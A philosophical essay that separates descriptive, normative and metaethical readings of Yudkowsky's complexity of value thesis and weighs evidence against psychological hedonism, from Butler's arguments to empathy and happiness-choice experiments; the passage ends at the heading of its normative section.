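# Three readings of the complexity of value thesis: descriptive, normative and metaethical

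## What the complexity of value thesis says, and the three claims inside it

The complexity of value thesis is the claim that human values have no short, exact description. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, put it forward in blog posts from 2007 on. He wanted to explain why nobody should expect to make a superintelligent machine safe by giving it one simple goal, such as making people happy. The thesis has since become a common premise in work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to have.

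The dispute behind the thesis predates computers. Philosophers distinguish final goods, which are good for their own sake, from instrumental goods, which are good for what they bring about. Monists hold that there is one kind of final good, and pluralists that there are several. Hedonism, the most familiar monist view, holds that pleasure is the only final good and pain the only final bad. A hedonist can agree that friendship, knowledge and freedom matter a great deal, since they tend to make lives more pleasant, but denies that they would matter if they made no difference to anyone's pleasure or pain.

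Yudkowsky's thesis resembles pluralism stated in the vocabulary of computer science, but it is harder to classify because his posts use "value" both for what people want and for what is good. They also contain a view about why anything is good at all. Whether the thesis is true, and whether a hedonist has to reject it, depends on which of these three claims he means.

### From the blog posts to the 2011 paper

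Yudkowsky wrote the first posts for the group blog *Overcoming Bias* in November and December 2007. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) he gave his version of the distinction between ends and means. In his example, a man's sister has pneumonia. The man's utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, assigns 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. He believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, and he gives her the penicillin. The utility function assigns no value to penicillin itself. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would no longer want to give it to her, but he would still want her to live. Yudkowsky's "terminal values" are the things that the utility function itself ranks, which makes them facts about a decision maker. But a few paragraphs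 earlier he had introduced them as things that are "desirable without conditioning on other consequences", and "desirable" can mean either that someone desires a thing or that the thing deserves to be desired.

Other posts from the same weeks argued that people have many terminal values. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) Yudkowsky traced the variety to natural selection, which gave human ancestors separate appetites for food, sex, status and learning instead of a single wish to leave descendants. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a device, the Outcome Pump, that brings about whatever its user specifies by any route that physics allows. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he asks the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks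 her neck. Each fix leaves another gap, because the wish has to rank every outcome the device might produce, and the right ranking depends on everything the user cares about, including his mother's health and state of mind, the family dog and the lives of strangers. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In May 2024 he added a note to correct a misreading, explaining that the story concerns the length of a description of human values and that he had never meant it as a prediction that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand them.

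The thesis got its technical wording in Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (December 2007), a reply to people who believed they had found the one simple utility function a superintelligence needs. His example is someone who proposes that the machine should maximise complexity, and who claims that it would encourage a mother's love for her children because the relationship is complex. Yudkowsky objected that a machine that wanted only complexity would go on searching for something more complex than a mother and child. He also argued that the proposer reasons backwards, praising complexity because it supposedly protects a mother's love, when someone who valued only complexity would praise a mother's love for being complex. He concluded that human values have "high Kolmogorov complexity", which means roughly that even the shortest program that spells them out is long. He compared hoping to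 compress a morality into a simple rule to hoping to compress a large computer file into 10 bits.

In January 2009, in *Value is Fragile*, he added that a description of human values with one piece missing may be worth almost nothing. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values except the dislike of repetition might replay a single perfect experience until the end of time. In 2011 he presented the argument at an academic conference in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, "Friendly AI" being his name for the project of building a superintelligence whose effects are good. He argued that the problem can be solved, but not simply or trivially, and he recommended that designers have the machine learn human values in detail. A longer version of the paper is titled *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. That title is a claim about which futures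 would be good, and someone could accept everything in *Thou Art Godshatter* and still doubt it.

### Arbital's statement of the thesis

The fullest statement is *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about alignment. To illustrate the thesis, it borrows a list from the philosopher William Frankena's textbook *Ethics* of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list's eighteen entries include life and consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness, truth, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, a just distribution of goods, power, self-expression, freedom, security, novelty and a good name. A later edit of the corresponding entry on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts, adds that the "etc." at the end is the tricky part, since the list may leave out a great many values.

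One objection is that the entries are means to one another, and that people want freedom, for example, because it makes them happy. Arbital replies by asking what a very powerful agent would do if it wanted only happiness. A weak agent that could only nudge the world might nudge it towards freedom, but a powerful one would find something that produces more happiness, such as a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness. Anyone who thinks this outcome lacks something cannot have wanted freedom only as a means to happiness. The test works well for finding out what a person wants, but a hedonist may take it to show only that the person's wants go beyond what is good.

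Arbital divides the thesis into three sub-propositions, which together would imply it. *Intrinsic complexity* is the proposition that value consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Arbital illustrates this with a programmer who tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After further explanation it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a perfect simulation. The programmer then explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each explanation adds something that nobody could have derived from the earlier ones.

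*Incompressibility* is the proposition that attempts to reduce human value to a simple principle fail, and that no simple instruction will happen to steer an AI to outcomes of high value. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since a crude instruction might produce excellent results by luck even if value itself were intricate. Arbital's examples of failed reductions are Jeremy Bentham's early attempt to reduce all value to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that all human value comes down to better compression of sensory information. There is no general proof that every such proposal must fail, but Arbital gives a reason to expect failure, drawn from the mathematics of compression.

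The Kolmogorov complexity K(*x*) of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints *x* and stops. The program's running time doesn't matter. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a short loop prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints the record is much shorter than the record itself. Changing the programming language changes K(*x*) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to the other.

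Most strings are like the coin tosses, and a count of programs proves it. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. To shorten one of them by *k* bits or more, one needs a program of at most *n* − *k* bits. The number of such programs is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1,

and each program outputs at most one string. So the share of strings that anyone can shorten by *k* bits or more is below 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ / 2ⁿ, which is 1 in 2ᵏ⁻¹. For strings of eight bits, of which there are 256, only 63 programs have five bits or fewer, so less than a quarter of the strings can lose three bits. The length of the string drops out of the result. Only the saving matters.

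Arbital applies the theorem to strings of 1000 bytes and says that fewer than 1 in 1024 can be compressed to 990 bytes. This is true, but the correct bound is far smaller, at 1 in 2⁷⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²³, because ten bytes are 80 bits. The figure of 1024 is 2¹⁰, the bound for saving 11 bits, so Arbital probably counted bytes as bits. The correct bound strengthens Arbital's case. But the theorem is about strings chosen at random. The first 1000 bytes of the binary digits of pi look as patternless as coin tosses, yet a short program can print them. Counting strings cannot settle whether human values are more like the coin tosses or more like pi.

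*Fragility*, the last of the sub-propositions, concerns the effect of errors in specifying value. Suppose that an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1000 bytes, and an AI has 950 of them. Arbital suggests that the result could be 0% of the value rather than 95%, for example because the missing bytes held the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy the life in question. An older LessWrong wiki entry, *Complexity of value*, compares this to dialing nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which does not reach a person who is 90% similar to the caller's friend. The analogy is persuasive only if values are as sensitive to errors as phone numbers are, and the definition of Kolmogorov complexity does not imply this. A long description may tolerate errors well, as a long novel tolerates misprints. A small target also need not be hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence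 and Compromise* (2025) starts from a related premise, that without a serious, coordinated effort only a narrow range of likely futures capture most of the value achievable. It then points out that very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, but engineers found them anyway.

Arbital also gives a truth condition for the thesis, which differs from the slogan about Kolmogorov complexity. Roughly, the thesis is true if no workable and morally acceptable method of AI development offers a reliably knowable way to write an AI's object-level preferences briefly and still achieve enough of the possible value. "Enough" may be 90% of the possible value, or even 20%. "Object-level" preferences describe the desired world directly. An instruction to find out what humans would want after reflection may be short, but the AI must look elsewhere for the content, and Arbital classes it as a "meta"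 solution that the thesis does not exclude. Because the short description must be "reliably knowable", the thesis can be true even if one exists, provided nobody can identify it.

The requirement that the method be workable and acceptable covers an unusual case. Arbital describes a hypothetical 100-state Turing machine that simulates whole evolutionary histories until it finds a species much like humanity, then outputs what that species values. The complete instructions for a two-symbol machine of this size fit in about 225 bytes. If such a machine existed, human value would have low Kolmogorov complexity, and the thesis as worded in the 2007 post would be false. Arbital's version would still hold, because the simulation would need an absurd amount of computation and would create and discard billions of thinking beings. The most careful form of the thesis is therefore about what programmers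 can write down and use, and Kolmogorov complexity is a rough stand-in for that.

### The number of goods and the length of their description

The number of final goods and the length of an exact description of them are separate quantities. There can be few or many goods, and in either case the description can be short or long. A reader who comes to the thesis from moral philosophy will probably take it as pluralism, the claim that there are many final goods. Yudkowsky encouraged this reading in *Fake Utility Functions*, where he wrote of human values that "there are lots of them—high Kolmogorov complexity", which seems to equate the two quantities.

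| | Short exact description | Long exact description |
|---|---|---|
| **One final good** | Diamond, and the more the better | "Worthwhile happiness", as Arbital describes it |
| **Several final goods** | Diamond, salt and ice, at fixed rates of exchange | Frankena's list, if no entry reduces to another |

Diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to four others, so an agent that wants only diamond has one final good with a short description. An agent that wants diamond, salt and ice for their own sake, and counts a gram of one as worth a fixed number of grams of another, is a pluralist by any definition, but its values would still fit in a few lines. Arbital's main illustration of intrinsic complexity is worthwhile happiness, because the explanation of what makes happiness worthwhile never seems to end. A monist could fully accept this illustration, since worthwhile happiness is a single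 good.

The number of goods by itself adds little to the length of a program that specifies value. Fixing a rate of exchange to about one part in a thousand takes 10 bits, so eighteen rates, one for each entry on Frankena's list, take 180 bits, or less than 23 bytes. Rates that vary with circumstances would take more, but if the list is hard to write as a program, most of the difficulty must lie in defining the entries, such as exactly what counts as friendship, beauty, or a just distribution. Arbital offers two grounds for the intuition behind the thesis. The first is that Frankena's list has more than one item, which supports pluralism but is almost no evidence about length. The second is that many of the terms seem to have no simple definition that separates the valuable forms from the worthless ones. This is evidence about length, and it would be equally strong if the list had a single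 entry.

The distinction matters especially for hedonism. Refuting hedonism requires showing that something besides pleasure is good for its own sake. A proof that pleasure takes a million bytes to define would not do that, though it would show that hedonism is very hard to program into a machine by hand.

### Three claims

The thesis conflates three claims about value. The *descriptive claim* is that human beings want many different things for their own sake. It belongs to psychology, and experiments and observation can provide evidence for or against it. The *normative claim*, which belongs to ethics, is that many things are good for their own sake and none of them reduces to another. The *metaethical claim* is that things are valuable because of facts about human psychology. It belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what, if anything, makes judgements of value true.

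*Fake Utility Functions* states the descriptive claim most plainly. "A human brain implements a thousand shards of desire", Yudkowsky wrote. He called it a descriptive fact about human beings that parents' love for their children, children's love for their parents and the love between men and women do not derive from one another or from any other value; a mother needs no moral philosophy to love her daughter. This does not imply that any of these loves is good. In the next paragraph, however, Yudkowsky made an evaluative claim when he warned that a superintelligence lacking just one human value could bring about a fate worse than death.

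Arbital uses the most clearly normative language, saying that "there isn't a simple core to normativity". It contrasts value with the discovery of facts. Good reasoning about facts may come down to preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence, whereas value has "a large number of independent ideal 'gears'". Likewise, a one-line summary in the revision history of LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, which preserves the Arbital text, attributes high algorithmic complexity to "normative value". Strictly, these phrases are mostly about description length, though the talk of independent gears comes close to pluralism about what is good.

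*Value is Fragile* comes closest to making the metaethical claim. Yudkowsky argued there that changing human morals for the better requires a criterion of improvement, and that this criterion is "physically represented in our brains, and our brains alone". It would take a further step to say that the criterion is correct because human brains contain it. Beliefs about prime numbers are also physically represented in brains, and nobody concludes that brains make numbers prime. Yudkowsky also wrote that valuable things appear because "a goal system that values them takes action to create them", which explains how they come to exist rather than what makes them valuable. Readers have often taken both lines in the stronger sense, and the surrounding argument, in which a universe without human values holds only "moral noise", makes it easy to do so.

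In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky slid from a normative question to a descriptive answer about his own values. He recalled the futurist Greg Stock's prediction that pills would one day give people the joy of scientific discovery more intensely than science does. Yudkowsky replied that he would never take them. He then stated the question as "whether we should care about the things that make us happy", apart from the happiness. What follows is mostly reports about himself. He would not enter a simulation and fall in love with a character in it, even if he could forget afterwards that it was a simulation. He wants people to reach a good future by their own efforts, without a hidden puppet master. From these reports he concluded that "my decision system has a lot of terminal values", none of which he could reduce to happiness or to another value.

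The step may be sound, since most moral philosophers work by reflecting carefully on cases, and a firm preference that survives reflection may be good evidence about what is good. But the step needs a premise, such as the one in the old LessWrong wiki entry that all values are morally relevant. From this premise, the entry argues that philosophers who look for simple principles of ethics are probably wrong. It also grants that the premise can be denied without contradiction. Perhaps only some of the things people value are morally relevant, and those may be few enough for a simple theory. Hedonists, for example, hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain are morally relevant.

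Arbital makes a similar but larger concession. It claims that no one could encode Frankena's list in a page of computer code, but adds that nobody can establish this definitely without first settling on a metaethics, such as reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's particular judgements and general principles fit together after full reflection. The thesis follows quickly from the variety of people's wants if value is whatever they now want, but that variety might not last if value is what they would endorse in reflective equilibrium. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent writer on LessWrong, made this objection in *What's wrong with simplicity of value*. He wrote that he could recognise boredom in himself as an emotion and a habit and still see no clear reason to turn it into a preference about the future. People who begin with a strong intuition that morality is simple might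 arrive at simple values after reflection. And if what is good does not depend on human minds at all, a survey of human wants is at most indirect evidence about it.

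## The descriptive claim: people want many different things for their own sake

The descriptive claim is that human beings typically want many different things for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* article calls such desires basic. A person has a basic desire independently of any thought about what else its object will bring about, while a non-basic desire depends on such a thought. In Yudkowsky's penicillin example, the man's desire to give his sister the drug is non-basic, and his desire that she live is basic.

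The descriptive claim's chief rival is psychological hedonism, the claim that people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. A psychological hedonist accepts that people pursue friendship, money, knowledge and revenge, but holds that these desires are non-basic, and that people would lose them if they stopped expecting pleasure from their objects. A long list of things people pursue, such as Frankena's, is therefore no evidence against psychological hedonism. Pursuits that end in pain are no evidence against it either, because the theory is about what people expect. For example, a man who steps into a scalding shower may have done so because he expected warm water.

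Hedonism usually holds that people want only their own pleasure for its own sake. A looser form allows them to want other people's pleasure for its own sake too, so evidence of unselfish concern refutes the usual form but not the looser one. Refuting hedonism is also easier than establishing the descriptive claim. One basic desire for something other than pleasure would refute hedonism, but someone whose only basic desires were for pleasure and knowledge would give little support to the claim that people want many different things for their own sake.

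### Butler's distinction

The classic case against psychological hedonism comes from the English bishop Joseph Butler, in his *Fifteen Sermons* (2nd ed., 1729). Butler pointed out that people desire esteem, knowledge and the love of others, none of which is the same as pleasure. David Hume later added hunger, thirst, fame, power, vengeance and the wish for another person's happiness.

Butler's argument depends on distinguishing between wanting an object, feeling pleasure on getting it, and wanting it for the sake of that pleasure, which are easily confused. Suppose a woman wants her town's football team to win and is delighted when it does, while her neighbour, who doesn't care about football, feels nothing. The victory pleases her because she already wanted it, so the pleasure seems to presuppose the desire and can hardly be what the desire was for. Butler made the same point about food.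 If people had no appetite for it, eating would be no more enjoyable than swallowing a stone.

Butler's argument does not prove that every desire for an external thing is basic. Some pleasures need no earlier desire, as when a child tastes sugar for the first time, and a person who has enjoyed one victory may want the next because she expects to enjoy it too. But Butler did remove the most popular reason for believing in hedonism, by showing that his own view also predicts that people usually feel good when they get what they want.

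The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Butler and Hume arguably refuted the strong thesis that every desire has one's own pleasure as its only object. The version that distinguishes basic from non-basic desires survives, because its defenders can say that people want esteem or knowledge only for the pleasure they expect from it. They can explain any action this way, but they need a reason to believe the explanations. One common reason is that hedonism unifies the theory of motivation, since pleasure clearly motivates people sometimes and could explain the remaining cases too. But one could unify the theory equally well by claiming that people always act to survive, or to live with integrity, and with enough ingenuity one could explain every action in those terms. Such an explanation is credible only if it is more plausible than the obvious one.

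### What natural selection explains

Yudkowsky's main argument that people want many different things is based on how those wants evolved. In *Thou Art Godshatter* he asks why natural selection, which spreads genes only according to how many copies they leave, did not produce people who want only to spread their genes. Such people are possible in principle. They would eat because they knew that starving people leave no descendants, and they would give up sweets once sweets began to harm their chances of reproducing. They would have no use for birth control. They would not need a separate appetite for food or drive to explore, because they would eat or explore whenever they saw that it helped them reproduce.

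He explains their absence by the order in which brains acquired their abilities. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any could plan far ahead. No animal could foresee that eating fat now would keep its young alive through the winter, but brains evolved that generated a reward whenever the animal ate fat, so it could learn which prey tasted best. Each reward came soon after the behaviour and was only distantly correlated with reproduction. Separate rewards evolved in this way for eating, building nests, driving off competitors, helping siblings and forming alliances.

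When human ancestors began to reason about consequences in general, they already had these rewards, and the smallest change was to apply the new reasoning to getting them. A single wish to leave descendants would have required rebuilding the whole system around the concept of genetic fitness, and nobody had a concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. The old wants persisted when circumstances changed, so people now seek out chocolate, recorded music and sex with birth control, whether or not these help them reproduce.

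This explains well why people don't care mainly about spreading their genes and why so many different things reward them, but it doesn't settle what they want when they plan. Yudkowsky writes that early planners worked out how to get "the existing reinforcers", and a reinforcer could be either the apple or its pleasant taste. If the planners wanted apples, warmth and the safety of their children, the descriptive claim is true. If they wanted only the good feeling that each of these produced, selection gave people a single want with many triggers, and psychological hedonism is true.

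The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson tried to close this gap in their 1998 book *Unto Others*. A parent who wants only her own pleasure will rescue her child if she notices the danger, feels distress at it and judges that a rescue is the best way to end the distress. A parent who also wants the child to be safe has a second, more direct route to the same action. Two routes fail less often than one, so selection should tend to favour parents of the second kind. This argument has some force, but it fits poorly with Yudkowsky's account, in which selection kept the old reward machinery because a redesign was too hard. For all anyone knows, a strong enough link between a child's danger and a parent's distress was easier to evolve than a separate desire for the child's safety.

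### The mother and the pill

If the history is neutral, we have to judge by cases. Yudkowsky discusses one in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, in which a philosopher claims that a mother helps her son only because believing that he is well makes her happy. Someone objects that a mother may push her son out of the path of a truck and die. The philosopher answers that she still valued that choice above the others, because of the feeling of importance she attached to it.

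Yudkowsky objects that this changes the subject. The philosopher first claimed that the mother was trying to bring about a happy state of her own mind, but his answer is about how strongly she was moved to act. Every deliberate action has some strongest motive behind it, so if hedonism meant only that, nobody could disagree with it and we would learn nothing about mothers from it.

A better hedonist reply is that the mother may expect to be wretched for the rest of her life if she lets her son die. If a pleasant life counts as positive, a wretched one as negative and death as zero, dying may be the best result she can get for herself. Her sacrifice is therefore weaker evidence against hedonism than it looks, because she may be avoiding her own misery as well as saving her son.

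A small change to the case separates them. Suppose she could let the truck hit her son and then take a pill that erased every memory of him and left her contented for the next forty years. If she trusted the pill and wanted only her own pleasure, she would have good reason to stand still. Most parents would presumably find the offer appalling. The hedonist can reply that the thought of her son's death horrifies her now and that she acts to stop the horror, but the pill would stop it too. The horror may well cause her to move, but her aim is still to save his life.

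In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky refused pills that would give him the joy of scientific discovery without the discovery, although he accepted that they would be more fun than science. Greg Stock thought that real discovery could not compete with the pills, as psychological hedonism implies, and seemed surprised by the refusal. Unlike the mother's case, this one also bears on the looser form of hedonism. A person who wanted only pleasure, for himself and everyone else, would want mothers to save their sons, but he would have no reason to prefer real discoveries to the pills unless the discoveries were useful to someone.

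The refusal is limited evidence, though, because it is only one man's statement about a product that does not exist. People may turn down such a pill because they fear addiction or simply distrust it, and the same doubt applies to answers about Robert Nozick's experience machine, a similar thought experiment about what is good. The example does show clearly how demanding the reduction to happiness is. Yudkowsky notes that someone who takes ibuprofen while writing a blog post does feel less pain as a result, but the relief need not have been the most important reason for taking it. Hedonism requires pleasure to be the only thing people ultimately aim at, so showing that pleasure is always among the results is not enough.

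His own wants still depend partly on pleasure. He says that he would not value a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them, and that everything he values involves people and their experiences somewhere. He wants a real discovery together with someone's joy in it. This still contradicts hedonism, since the joy alone would not satisfy him. But the descriptive claim does not require people to want things unrelated to anyone's experience.

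### Experiments on helping

Psychologists have run experiments to test whether people ever help others for the others' sake. In the best-known study, *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) had 44 female college students watch another young woman, who was acting, appear to receive electric shocks. Each student could then offer to take the remaining shocks herself.

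Half the students learned that the victim's values and interests resembled their own, which was meant to increase their empathy, and the other half learned that the victim's were different. Half of each group expected to watch only the first two of ten rounds of shocks if they refused to help, so escape was easy. The rest expected to watch all ten. A student who mainly wants to end her own distress should help only when she would otherwise have to keep watching, while one who wants the victim's suffering to stop should help even when she can leave. The table gives the share of students who offered to help in each group of eleven.

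| | Escape easy | Escape difficult |
|---|---|---|
| **Low empathy** | 18% | 64% |
| **High empathy** | 91% | 82% |

Only two of the eleven low-empathy students with an easy exit volunteered, compared with 26 of the 33 students in the other groups. Among high-empathy students, an easy exit had no detectable effect. A second experiment, which induced empathy in a different way, found the same pattern. However, the groups were so small that one student's choice changes a group's volunteering rate by nine percentage points.

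An egoist can explain the result without altruism, because leaving the room may not be much of an escape if the student expects to keep thinking about the victim. C. Daniel Batson, who led the 1981 study, later reported two experiments by the psychologist Eric Stocks that tested this by leading some people to expect that they would soon forget the person in need. Both again favoured altruism. Batson's group also found that people who felt empathy were in a better mood after learning that a fellow student would escape the shocks, even when they had done nothing to help her, which counts against the idea that they only wanted the satisfaction of having helped. A hedonist could still reply that they wanted the good mood, however it came about, though on Butler's view they would hardly have been pleased unless they had wanted her to escape.

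Another possibility is that people who feel empathy help because they fear looking selfish. An experiment by Fultz and others in 1986 seemed to rule this out, but when McCauley, McCullough and McAuliffe (2022) repeated it with a much larger sample in *Does Empathy Promote Helping by Activating Altruistic Motivation*, the result was less clear. Volunteering did not depend on whether others would know about it, which is evidence against this explanation. But instructions to imagine the needy person's perspective did not significantly increase volunteering either, so the replication lacked the effect that altruism was supposed to explain. People who reported more empathic concern did help more, but this is a correlation, and generous people may both feel more concern and help more.

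The instructions may be part of the problem. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, combined the results of experiments of this type and found that telling people to stay objective reduced their empathic concern, while telling them to imagine the other's perspective did not raise it significantly above that of people given no instructions. Many experiments that seemed to add empathy may therefore have compared ordinary empathy with suppressed empathy. That comparison is still informative, but it gives less direct support to the idea that adding empathy creates a new motive.

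In 1997 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his co-workers offered a different explanation. They proposed that empathy goes with helping because people feel a sense of oneness with the person in need, and that someone who helps in this state is partly helping herself. If this is right, the helping may not be altruism in the strict sense. But it would not support psychological hedonism, because wanting the good of a self that has come to include somebody else is not the same as wanting pleasure.

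Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, argued that people help others for various selfish reasons and also because empathy makes them want to benefit the other person. That seems the most reasonable interpretation of the experiments, but they do not establish it firmly. They also cannot show that people want anything besides pleasure for themselves and others, since a hedonist who wants others to have pleasure can also want to relieve their pain.

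### Choices that depart from predicted happiness

Economists have asked people directly whether they would choose what they expect to make them happiest. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and 633 students at Cornell University. They wrote 13 hypothetical choices between two options, such as a job paying $80,000 that allows about seven and a half hours of sleep and one paying $140,000 that allows six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

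The two answers agreed 83% of the time, but this does not strongly support hedonism. Butler's distinction applies here, because people who want a job for its own sake also expect to be happier if they get it. Both theories therefore predict agreement, and only the disagreements can distinguish between them.

Mistakes and carelessness would produce disagreements in both directions about equally often, but these were lopsided. In the Denver sample, 12% of respondents thought they would be happier with more sleep but chose the money, while only 1% did the reverse. Among the Cornell students, the figures were 23% and 1%. The gap was largest for the choice between following one's interests and taking a more practical career. Of the students who expected a difference in happiness, 62% thought they would be happier following their interests, but only 30% said they would do it. As a check, the survey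 included a choice between an apple and an orange, where happiness should be nearly all that matters. Only 5% of answers disagreed, and in no clear direction.

Part of the gap came from asking the same person both questions, which may lead people to contrast their answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average difference fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

Benjamin and colleagues also had the Cornell students rate the options on eleven other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and adding all eleven aspects raised this only to 41%. But among students who expected the same happiness, some of the aspects still predicted choice, chiefly a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status. Their weights were much smaller than the weight on one's own happiness (0.12 for purpose, against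 0.46). These weights remained significant after a correction for errors in the ratings, based on 230 students who took the survey twice.

In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues also studied a real and important choice. They surveyed 561 students at American medical schools shortly after the students had ranked the hospital residencies they wanted. The trade-offs implied by these rankings differed substantially from those implied by the happiness the students expected. Ratings of life satisfaction came closer to the rankings than ratings of felt happiness did. This counts against hedonism, since felt happiness is nearer to pleasure.

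A hedonist cannot explain either study's results by saying that people misjudged what would make them happy, because both studies compared choices with the respondents' own predictions. He can reply instead that people often follow rules of thumb. In all seven of the 2012 scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. Few people want money for its own sake, so they may have learned to take the higher salary without asking what it is for. Purpose and control over one's life are more plausible as final aims, but a regression cannot show whether people want them for their own sake. The studies show that expected happiness does not fully determine what people choose, which is strong evidence against a simple hedonism and weaker evidence for any particular list of basic desires.

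### Wanting without liking

Brain research raises a further problem for hedonism, because the processes that make an animal pursue a reward seem to be separate from the ones that make it enjoy the reward. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied this in rats, whose faces show whether they like a taste. Sugar makes them lick their lips, as it does human babies, and bitter liquids make them gape. When the researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the parts of the brain that drive the pursuit of rewards, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But they still reacted to sugar water in their mouths with as much apparent pleasure as before. In other experiments, increasing dopamine made rats work harder for sugar without making them seem to like it any more.

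Berridge calls the process that dopamine drives "wanting", in quotation marks, to separate it from ordinary desires that involve a thought about the future. He and Robinson used it to explain addiction, in which people may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less. An addict who pursues a drug he no longer expects to enjoy is a counterexample to hedonism, if he is not just avoiding withdrawal. The finding also weakens the inference from Yudkowsky's evolutionary story to a single want for good feelings, since a reward can guide behaviour without promising pleasure. But it isn't evidence that people want the things they crave for their own sake, in the sense that matters to the descriptive claim, because a craving may be closer to a reflex than to an aim.

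### One scale of comparison

A sceptic might accept all this and still argue that people ultimately want one thing. To choose between a holiday and a new roof, the brain has to compare them, and brain scans suggest that activity in one region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rises with the value a person puts on options as different as snacks and sums of money. The sceptic concludes that if every option gets a score on the same scale, a high score is the one thing people want.

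The formal model in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the mother's utility function is U = 10S + H, where S is 1 if her son lives and 0 if he dies, and H is the amount of pleasure in the rest of her life. Pushing him clear of the truck gives S = 1 and H = 0, so U = 10. Letting him die and taking the pill might give S = 0 and H = 4, so U = 4. She compares the options on a single scale and pushes him, but the score depends on both his life and her pleasure, and U is not a third thing she is trying to get. A hedonist mother, with U = H, would take the pill. Both mothers compare their options by a single score, but they differ in what determines it.

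The philosopher who said that the first mother acted for the sake of her strong preference made the same mistake. In the model, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Yudkowsky compares treating expected utility as utility to a type error, which a programming language reports when a program uses one kind of data where another belongs. The first mother chooses the action because its expected utility is high, but that expected utility is not part of the future she wants to bring about. Similarly, a shopper who compares bread and shoes by price does not want either for the sake of its price.

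A common scale also proves little about how many things people want for their own sake. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising a single number. The theorem places no restriction on what the preferences are about, so it covers a person who wants only pleasure as well as one who wants twenty unrelated things. The lack of a common scale would not prove that people want many things either, because, as Yudkowsky points out in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, different kinds of happiness might be impossible to measure against one another.

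### How secure the claim is, and how much people differ

Psychological hedonism about one's own pleasure is probably false. There is no good argument for it, and it needs strained explanations of parents who would refuse the forgetting pill. The experiments on empathy and on predicted happiness also fit it badly, though neither set is conclusive. Fewer experiments bear on the looser form, that people want only pleasure for themselves and others. The evidence against that form is mostly what people say they would choose and the weight the Cornell students gave to purpose and control.

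The evidence that people have many basic desires is weaker than the evidence against hedonism. No experiment has counted anyone's basic desires, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even designing one that could separate basic from non-basic motives would be a serious challenge. People's own reports are unreliable too. Yudkowsky writes that "we don't know what our own values are", and that finding out takes error-prone detective work. Still, a person who appears to want company, knowledge, status and her children's safety goes on wanting each even when it brings her little pleasure, and the simplest explanation is that she wants each for its own sake. Unless someone finds a better common source for these wants than pleasure, the descriptive claim is very likely true of most people. It leaves open whether such wants would survive careful reflection.

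People weigh these things differently. When Benjamin and colleagues asked their three samples to choose between sleep and income, 75% of the national sample chose sleep, against 59% of the Denver patients and about 30% of the Cornell students. Some of this difference may come from the methods, since the national survey was by telephone and the others were on paper. Some of it surely comes from circumstances, because a student of 21 and a patient of 47 need different amounts of money and sleep. Differences in choice do not show that people have different basic desires. People may have the same desires in different strengths, or in the same strengths but with different beliefs about how to satisfy them.

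A recent study of unusually generous people has the same limitation. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) compared people who had donated organs to strangers with effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money. The organ donors tended to stand out for empathy and the effective altruists for reasoning ability, and both traits went with greater willingness to help distant strangers. But the study measured abilities, not final aims. An organ donor moved by a stranger's suffering and an effective altruist persuaded by an argument may want the same thing for its own sake, or one of them may also want to act consistently or to be a good person.

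## The normative claim: many things are good and none reduces to another

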